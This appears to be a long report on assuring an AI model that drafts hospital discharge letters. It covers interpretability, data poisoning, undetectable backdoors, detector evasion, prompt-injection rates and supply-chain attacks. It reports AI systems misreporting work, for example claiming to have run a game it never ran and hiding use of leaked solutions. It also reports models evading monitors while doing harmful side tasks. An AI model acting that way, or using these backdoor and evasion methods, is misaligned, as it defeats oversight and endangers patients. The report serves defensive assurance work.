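A mathematical objection applies to Integrated Gradients and to SHAP, which researchers have used to analyse clinical trials and alarms in intensive care. Both methods are "complete", which means that the scores for one case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for some baseline:

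$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

Here *φⱼ* is the score of feature *j*, *f*(*x*) is the output for the patient in question, and the last term is the average output for the baseline. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of dying from blood potassium alone, and both low and high levels are dangerous. The baseline patient has a low level and a risk of 10%. Mr Jones has a high level and also a risk of 10%. Potassium is the only feature, so its score must equal the difference in risk, which is zero. A doctor might conclude that potassium doesn't matter for Mr Jones, even though a small further rise could kill him.

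In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for scores that are both complete and "linear", a condition on how the method treats features that don't interact. If the model could be any ordinary neural network, these scores can do no better than random guessing at showing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the feature matters at all. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may be right for a particular model, but users need some other reason to think so. The methods also gave wrong answers in experiments on eight standard datasets.

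*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions when several features matter only together. It also proves that scores for groups of features can work in these cases. Medical notes contain many such groups. For example, in "no allergy to penicillin", neither "no" nor "allergy" means much alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model many times with altered inputs. This suits the hospital, because it needs no access to the weights. Take a record that describes a penicillin reaction in a nurse's note and also lists an unusual antibiotic. The testers produce 20 drafts from each version:

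| Version of the record | Drafts that list penicillin (invented results) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 20 of 20 |
| Without the nurse's note | 18 of 20 |
| With the note, but with the usual antibiotic | 19 of 20 |
| Without the note, and with the usual antibiotic | 0 of 20 |

The model uses either clue, so if the testers had removed one at a time, they would have concluded that neither mattered much. The hospital now knows that the model infers allergies from prescriptions and may therefore put allergies into letters for patients who have none. But this test explains the model's output for only one record, and testers can try only a small share of the possible changes.

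### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading theory is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they store each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

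A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. Let *x* be the outputs of the neurons at one point in the model, which researchers call activations. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

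$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of *x*. The second penalises large entries in *z*, so most end up at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the texts that give it a high value. One feature might be high for rashes and another for names of antibiotics.

A circuit is a set of features that work together to produce an output. To trace circuits, Anthropic (2025) trained a more readable substitute for part of a model and drew a graph of how the substitute's features affected one another on a single prompt. The researchers then changed features in the real model to check the graph's predictions. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for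 Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

Another example in that paper is closer to the hospital's work. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and a headache, and asked the model which further symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't include the term, and the model suggested asking about her vision. Suppressing those features changed the suggestion. This is good evidence of a faithful explanation, because the researchers intervened and got the result they expected.

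This kind of explanation is much weaker evidence of completeness. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and a patient's notes can run to thousands. Finding a circuit for one record also doesn't show that the model will use the same one for the next.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) in the same month. The team wanted to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better than classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder's features, particularly on requests unlike those in the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

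A probe might help the hospital more than a circuit would, though it explains very little. The supplier could train a probe to detect from the model's activations when the notes contain a drug reaction, and the hospital's software could then hold back the letter if it doesn't list one. Testers could measure how many omissions the probe catches, as they would for any other guard.

### Reading neurons directly

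Several research groups now think that single neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons described a circuit as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder did. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the idea to a wider audience in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped publish some of the early examples of unreadable neurons.

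Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one of Alibaba's open Qwen models that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

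In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more careful measurements of another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised parts, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron in words. Using these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing text that made a neuron fire from random text.

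Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to respond to unrelated things if you study only its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same each time. In work for Anthropic, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

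There is already some disagreement about how far this extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An investigator therefore has more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

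This is encouraging for research but a long way from supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000. A description that is right 95% of the time is wrong one time in 20, and random text is an easy comparison. A 2.9% rise in average error could also hide much larger changes on rare words, including drug names. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems nobody had seen yet. Researchers who describe a neuron by what it does on a collection of existing text still have to show that the description holds for other text.

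### Finding hidden behaviour before release

Even an incomplete explanation of a model's workings can help an auditor find a fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored it during training. One invented bias favoured recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it made no sense. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

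Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team failed. Like a hospital using a hosted model, it could only send the model prompts. The experiment doesn't establish how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams had other advantages, especially the training data. It also involved only one model, which had been deliberately altered.

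Newer tools put a model's activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two language models. The first turns an activation into a text description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without that model's training data.

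A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The two models could include wrong details that don't lower the score, or encode information in phrases that a human reader wouldn't understand. Auditors therefore need to confirm their findings in some other way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their case studies.

Anthropic already uses these descriptions when it decides whether to release a model. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, a Claude-based investigator compared transcripts with descriptions of the model's activations to find places where the two differed. People then reviewed the groups of findings. In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs" one version won decisively, although it had no way of running the game. The descriptions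 at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

Anthropic concluded that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment. The investigation was useful as a search for problems, but it can't provide a failure rate because monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts. The activations also came from an early version of the model, so some results may not apply to the version that customers use.

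Later assessments quantify such readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model's internal recognition of a test had affected what it did. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An assurer would need both estimates to correct the test results.

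Suppliers can also compare a model with an earlier version of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, and this comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, single neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

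The hospital cannot do any of this itself, but it can ask the supplier. One pattern in Anthropic's review was that a model's activations represented an important caveat that the model then left out of its answer. If the hospital finds ten letters that omit an allergy, the supplier could check for the same pattern in the activations behind them. If the activations show no sign of the allergy, the model probably missed it while reading, and giving it shorter records might help. If they show the allergy, the model left it out while writing, and the hospital might do better to change its instructions. The hospital would then need to test either change in the ordinary way. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could look inside the model without asking anyone, but would need specialists.

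### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and sometimes it is also useful, because the model works through the problem in the text. But the text can leave out what decided the answer, or give a method that the model didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

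Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such gaps in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

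The models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. When METR repeated the experiment later that year with hints that took several steps to use, the models' reasoning nearly always contained those steps. So written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to do the task. In the hospital's case, a strong model probably doesn't need to write anything to notice "allergic to penicillin", so its written reasoning may be less informative.

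Anthropic's 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1 give a mixed picture of newer models. In programming tasks where the files contained the solution, the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That test examined the model's final message, not its reasoning. In another test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. It succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and 16% to 17% of the time when it could. Showing the reasoning probably helped the monitor, but the model did about as well with reasoning switched off as with the most reasoning allowed. The absence of anything suspicious in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model is not carrying out a harmful task. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming less informative about what frontier models do.

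The hospital can still use written reasoning to get ideas, if the supplier lets customers see it. Suppose a letter omits a reaction to amoxicillin, and the reasoning includes "rash probably viral, not a true allergy". The hospital can add an instruction to list every suspected reaction, rerun the affected records, and see whether the omissions become rarer. This takes only an afternoon, so little is lost if the change doesn't help. If the omissions do become rarer, the explanation was useful even if it was incomplete.

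For live letters, requiring the model to quote the notes for each allergy is safer than asking it to explain itself, because the quotation is useful whether or not the model relied on it.

### Whether good outcomes are enough

Some people think this asks too much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medicine should ask whether an AI system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and that demanding an explanation may mean accepting a less accurate system. Doctors already use aspirin and lithium because they have good evidence of the results. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder.

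Much of this is right. People accept anaesthetics even though scientists still argue about how they work, and doctors have often adopted treatments because the mechanism sounded plausible, only to see them fail in trials. Given the poor record of importance scores, a hospital would be wrong to prefer an explanation to the results of checking 3,000 letters.

Evidence about a medicine stays valid because the substance stays the same. Amoxicillin made this year is the same molecule as the amoxicillin in a trial 30 years ago, and regulators inspect the factories to make sure of it. Test results for a language model apply only to the configuration tested, and even a pinned version is available only until the supplier withdraws it.

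Medicines also go through controlled trials, while most AI systems have only benchmark scores. The hospital could run a trial by randomly assigning each discharge either to a doctor who starts from the model's draft or to a doctor who writes the letter alone. Suppose doctors alone omit an allergy from 1 letter in 200, and doctors with the draft from 1 in 400. The trial would need about 9,400 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 discharges a day, that takes just over six months, which may be longer than the model version stays available. The trial would also support only the claim that the drafts make letters safer, not the claim of 1 in 10,000.

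Even in medicine, people rely on mechanisms when they have no results. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down certain statins, so more of the drug reaches the blood. Knowing this, pharmacologists can warn patients about other drugs that the enzyme breaks down, without waiting for a trial of each one. The hospital would need similar knowledge of its model to make claims about kinds of record it has never tested the model on. Nobody can yet provide that knowledge with enough confidence, so the hospital has to test the model on those records or keep them outside the operating domain.

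The hospital can follow London and rely on outcomes to assess missed allergies in ordinary use, because it can define a failure and sample enough records. Relying on outcomes is harder when somebody has hidden the behaviour, because a model, unlike a medicine, might detect a test or respond only to a secret trigger. An auditor with access to the model's activations may find hidden behaviour that thousands of ordinary tests miss, but the hospital can't conclude from an unsuccessful search that the model has none.

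## Checking the security of the model, its data and its suppliers

Nobody can search a model thoroughly for hidden behaviour, so the hospital also has to ask who could have added it. Most of the hospital's evidence so far rests on the assumption that failures are accidental, but someone might deliberately cause one by altering the training data, the model's weight file, a software library or a single note in a patient's record.

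### From training data to the patient's notes

A change at any link in this chain can undermine evidence that was sound the day before:

| Link | What somebody could alter | Evidence that no longer holds | What an assurer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Web pages, or the copies that a developer downloads | The argument that the model learned from sound examples | Records of sources and download dates |
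| Training | The training code, settings or random numbers | The developer's account of how it made the model | Who had access, and who approved each change |
| Weights | The stored file | All tests of the original file | A signature on the file that the servers load |
| Fine-tuning | Worked examples, or people's ratings of answers | Safety tests from before the fine-tuning | Who supplied the examples, and the results of new tests |
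| Software libraries | Code that loads the model or connects to it | Tests of the ordinary software | An inventory of components and their exact versions |
| Serving | Instructions, filters, or the choice of model that answers | Results for the tested configuration | The supplier's change records, and daily runs of fixed records |
| Inputs in use | Text in notes, letters and files | Failure rates measured on ordinary records | Results of simulated attacks, and limits on what the model can do |

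Some of these attacks are ordinary software breaches. If a thief steals a password or slips malicious code into a library, it matters little that the computer runs a language model. Engineers can usually find the bad code, remove it and show that it is gone. Poisoned data and hostile text in a patient's notes exploit the way the model learns from text and acts on it, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. One incident can involve both kinds of attack, for example if someone uses an ordinary breach to get into a supplier's storage and replace the weights.

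### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting training data to change what a model learns. Early researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could get data into a large training set, without asking how. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to do this.

One way to tamper with training data involved image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses with captions. Everyone who used such a list had to download the pictures again, and some of the addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. Controlling 0.01% of either of two popular datasets would have cost $60. The other way involved Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but dataset makers relied on periodic snapshots that copied the articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before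 an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even after volunteers removed it from the site.

The prices and datasets are now out of date. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time, and after they warned the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets they had studied added integrity checks. These checks use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if the file does. Users can then reject any picture that differs from the one the maintainer first saw. However, they will also reject pictures that a website has only resized, and the checks don't protect them from a page that was malicious from the start.

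Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers used to express the amount an attacker needs as a share, which made large models look safer because even a small share of an enormous dataset is a lot of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began like ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish.

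The attack was meant to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about one document in 600,000 if all were equally long. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Using 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

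These experiments don't show that 250 documents could make the hospital's model drop penicillin from a letter. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the models were much smaller than today's best. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

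Later work supports some optimism about this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated an attacker who plants comments in public web discussions to make models prefer one named thing over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the largest dose of planted comments raised this preference from 55.3% to 73.9%. After instruction tuning, the model kept about 40% of the effect, while models ten to twenty times as large kept under 15%. But these models are tiny, and the experiment measured a general preference, not a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poisoning depended on the model's size and how far it had been trained, so the figure of 250 does not hold for all models and stages of training.

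The hospital can check almost none of this. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Anthropic says it removes duplicates and filters the data. Even with the full list of documents, the hospital would be unlikely to spot 250 bad ones.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

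A dishonest supplier could do more than an outsider who plants web pages. Suppose a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans, and the model does well on the bank's own test cases. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the company could still have kept a secret way to turn any rejection into an approval. It would only have to change the application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

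Their most general construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one with the matching public key. The company adds a part to the model that treats some digits of the application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, this part flips the decision; otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. As long as nobody can forge signatures, no tester without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.

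To see how little random testing helps, suppose a valid signature has a chance of 1 in 2¹²⁸ of turning up by luck. The chance that 30,000 test cases include one is

$$1-\left(1-2^{-128}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx \frac{30{,}000}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-34}$$

Cleverer tests don't help either, because the proof covers every efficient way of choosing them.

That proof is about testers who can only run the model. An inspector who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple types of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. Here the company trains the model in the standard way on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An inspector with all the weights and training data still could not feasibly tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes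 that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are hard. Cryptographers believe that they are, but nobody has proved it.

The stronger result does not cover the models that hospitals use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later extension to language models relies on a still-impractical way of scrambling programs. Researchers are extending the approach to other networks, including pre-trained image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stricter form of undetectability, under which even unlimited computing power would not help the inspector.

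The weaker result does cover the hospital's own tests of its hosted model, so no number of clean letters can rule out a backdoor planted by the model's developers.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that don't require finding the backdoor, and each has a serious weakness:

- The supplier could prove mathematically that it carried out the training as agreed. This takes much more computing than the training alone, somebody trustworthy has to provide the random numbers, and it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the training.
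- The customer could train the model a little further in the hope of breaking the backdoor, but a supplier can build a signature-based backdoor that survives this.
- The customer could add random noise to every input. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and noise in a medical note would also garble the drug names.

### What detectors have found

An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options than a dishonest supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender can reconstruct a secret rule if it reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. The attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard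 for the model to learn.

Kaneko confirmed this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a simple secret rule, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. For a rule chosen to be hard to learn, both sides did no better than guessing. But the defender needs the model's weights and a good sample of triggers, and such a sample is usually unavailable before an attack.

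Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner needs no sample. It has the model generate text freely, in the hope that memorised pieces of the poisoned data will appear. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. If 1 in 100 models had a backdoor of this kind, a clean scan would reduce the chance that a particular model had one to about 1 in 800. A clean scan is therefore useful evidence, but only about backdoors like those in the test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same kind of free generation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts had anything to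 do with the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a method for finding backdoor triggers by examining a model's weights without running the model. In the paper's tests on two small models, the method identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of the 16 planted differently by an attacker who knew the method. An assurer who hears about a detector's success rate should therefore ask whether anyone has tried to evade it.

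Other detectors look for triggers in the inputs while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes one for adapters, the small add-on files that many developers use for fine-tuning. It rejected 98.5% of inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. At that rate, a hospital that writes 100 letters a day would get three or four false alarms daily, even if the model had no backdoor.

All these detectors need access to the model's internals. The hospital can ask its supplier which detectors it has run and on which version of the model.

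### Instructions hidden in the notes

Prompt injection requires no access to the training data or the weights. An attacker hides an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent may read the email and forward the messages. At the hospital, a nurse could paste a referral letter into the notes without knowing that it contains hidden text telling the model to treat earlier allergies as resolved.

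Attackers have succeeded against every leading model in public tests. The security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models. Its paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan then turned some of the best attacks into a benchmark.

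Developers have made rapid progress since. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reports that the model resisted 99.79% of injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The results for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries:

| Model and attack | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks |
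|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | At least one success in 8.5% of cases |
| Claude Fable 5.1, fixed attacks from the same benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, the same attacks | 15 | At least one success in 1.0% of cases |
| Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, and at least one in 31 of 40 scenarios |
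| Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger attacker of the same kind | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, and at least one in 38 of 40 scenarios |

The last two rows cover coding tasks and represent an unusually well-prepared attacker. Gray Swan trained its attacking software on the same scenarios it used for the test, which real attackers seldom know. Making many attempts would also increase a real attacker's risk of discovery. An extra safeguard that inspects incoming text cut the stronger attacker's success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

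In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's safety filters rerouted about 64% of the requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier whether another model ever answers in place of the one it chose, and include that model in its tests.

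### When an attacker chooses the input

The hospital's figure of 1 in 10,000 covers only ordinary use, and an average rate of successful attacks isn't enough to establish the risk from deliberate attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, which also makes the average misleading. If every attempt by the weaker of Gray Swan's two trained attackers had carried the same independent 9.26% risk, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken them all. But nine scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, so the others were easier to break than the average suggests. An attacker who discovers which scenarios are easier to break can concentrate on them.

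A working attack can also be reused. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Likewise, if a sentence in a referral template removes an allergy from one letter, it might do so every time a nurse pastes in that template.

The hospital is therefore safer if it assumes that an injection will sometimes succeed and limits what the injection can do. A model without tools can't send messages or alter records. The ordinary programs that copy the allergy field and search the notes for reactions can't follow an injected instruction, though an injection could still make the model leave out a reaction that the search program misses. Testers should plant harmless instructions in invented records to find out how often this happens.

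### Tampered files and compromised libraries

A model file can contain malicious code as well as weights, and some file formats let that code run as soon as a program loads the file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Loading either would have given an outsider control of the computer. The website's scanner did not flag the files because they were damaged, but the code ran before the damage caused an error. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report. Safer formats store only numbers, so loading a file runs no code, but the weights may still contain a backdoor.

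In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library that connects software to language models from different suppliers. The code stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. A hospital using one of those versions could have had the key to its model account stolen while the model kept working normally, so no test of the letters would have revealed the theft. Hospitals can reduce this risk by specifying exact versions of libraries, as they do for the model, and by waiting before they install new releases.

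Suppliers also have to protect the weights. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricts access to them, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. These measures make theft and tampering harder for outsiders, but someone with legitimate access could still make a harmful change.

### What signatures, inventories and standards add

To sign a model, the developer calculates a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the public key can later check who signed the file and whether it has changed. This would reveal that somebody had swapped the weights after signing, but not that the training data had been poisoned before it. The hospital never receives the file for its hosted model, so it has to ask whether the supplier's servers load only signed weights and whether an outside auditor has checked this.

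A software bill of materials is an inventory of components that lists every library and its version. For an AI system, it should also list the original model, any adapters and the datasets used in fine-tuning. A hospital with an up-to-date inventory could have checked within minutes whether it had a malicious version of LiteLLM, but only after somebody had discovered the problem. Data provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it, similarly lets a supplier trace which models learned from a source that turns out to be poisoned.

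NIST, the American standards institute, published a new edition of its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by when they occur in the model's life cycle. For generative AI, it covers supply-chain attacks, attacks by the user, and instructions that third parties insert into text the model processes. The hospital can compare its own list of threats with the taxonomy to find gaps. The taxonomy does not provide a pass-or-fail test for products or estimate how likely each attack is.

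ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 and has since turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. For instance, developers must publish hashes for the model components they release. They must also document where they obtained public training data, because people are likely to discover data poisoning only after training, if at all. A supplier that meets the standard is probably better organised and able to investigate an incident faster. Compliance doesn't show that the model has no backdoor, since no known check could establish that.

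### The hospital's supplier checks

The hospital should start with what it controls. It can list the libraries in its own software, store the key to the model account safely, and give the model access to one patient's record at a time. It can also plant test injections after every change of version. It then needs the following from the supplier, preferably in the contract:

| What to ask for | What to look for in the answer |
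|---|---|
| A description of the training and fine-tuning data | Whether the supplier can trace a bad source to the models that used it. "Public web data" is not enough |
| Results of backdoor scans | The exact version scanned, the kinds of backdoor covered, and tests against an attacker who knew the method |
| Controls on the weights | Signatures that the servers check before loading, and a second person's approval for any change |
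| Rates of successful prompt injection | Results for repeated attempts by an adaptive attacker, in the configuration the hospital will use |
| A list of every model that may answer | The conditions under which requests go to another model, and separate results for each |
| An inventory of the serving software | Who watches for newly discovered flaws, and how soon they fix them |
| Notice of security incidents | A deadline in hours, and enough detail to identify the affected letters |
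| An independent security audit | Whether it covered the AI service itself or only the supplier's offices and email |

A large supplier may refuse to share some of this, and a single hospital has little bargaining power, but it could join other hospitals in asking for one audit whose results they all receive. If the supplier won't say which model is answering, or won't report incidents, the hospital should choose another supplier, because it couldn't tell which of its test results still applied. If the supplier keeps only its training data secret, as most do, the hospital can go ahead with tighter limits on what the model can do. In that case, it should also be able to switch the model off and have doctors write the letters by hand.

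## Assembling the assurance case and deciding what it supports

The hospital now has test results, contracts, answers from its supplier and many unresolved doubts. It combines these in an assurance case, written so that someone who did none of the testing can follow the argument and see where it is weakest.

### The claim and the arguments for it

The hospital starts with the claim, including every limit it has accepted along the way:

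> When the pinned configuration drafts a discharge letter for an adult on one of the six general medical wards, and the record passes the operating-domain checks, at most 1 draft in 10,000 omits a drug allergy that staff recorded in the allergy field or in the typed notes of that admission. The claim covers drafts as they reach the doctor in ordinary use, not under deliberate attack.

The next step is to choose arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers build safety cases for AI and lists the claims, arguments and evidence that go into them.

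They distinguish claims based on assertions, constraints and capabilities. The hospital's figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assertion about what the system does. "No letter leaves without a doctor's approval" is a constraint, and "the model can recognise a reaction even if the nurse never writes 'allergy'" is a claim about capability. The hospital could use all five of their types of argument:

| Type of argument | Example from the hospital |
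|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Clinicians checked 3,000 drafts and found one omission |
| Comparative | The new version omits no more allergies than the old one on the same records |
| Causal or explanatory | An ordinary program copies the allergy field, so the model cannot drop an entry from it |
| Risk-based | Omissions are rare, and doctors catch some of them before a letter goes out |
| Normative | The supplier follows a recognised security standard |

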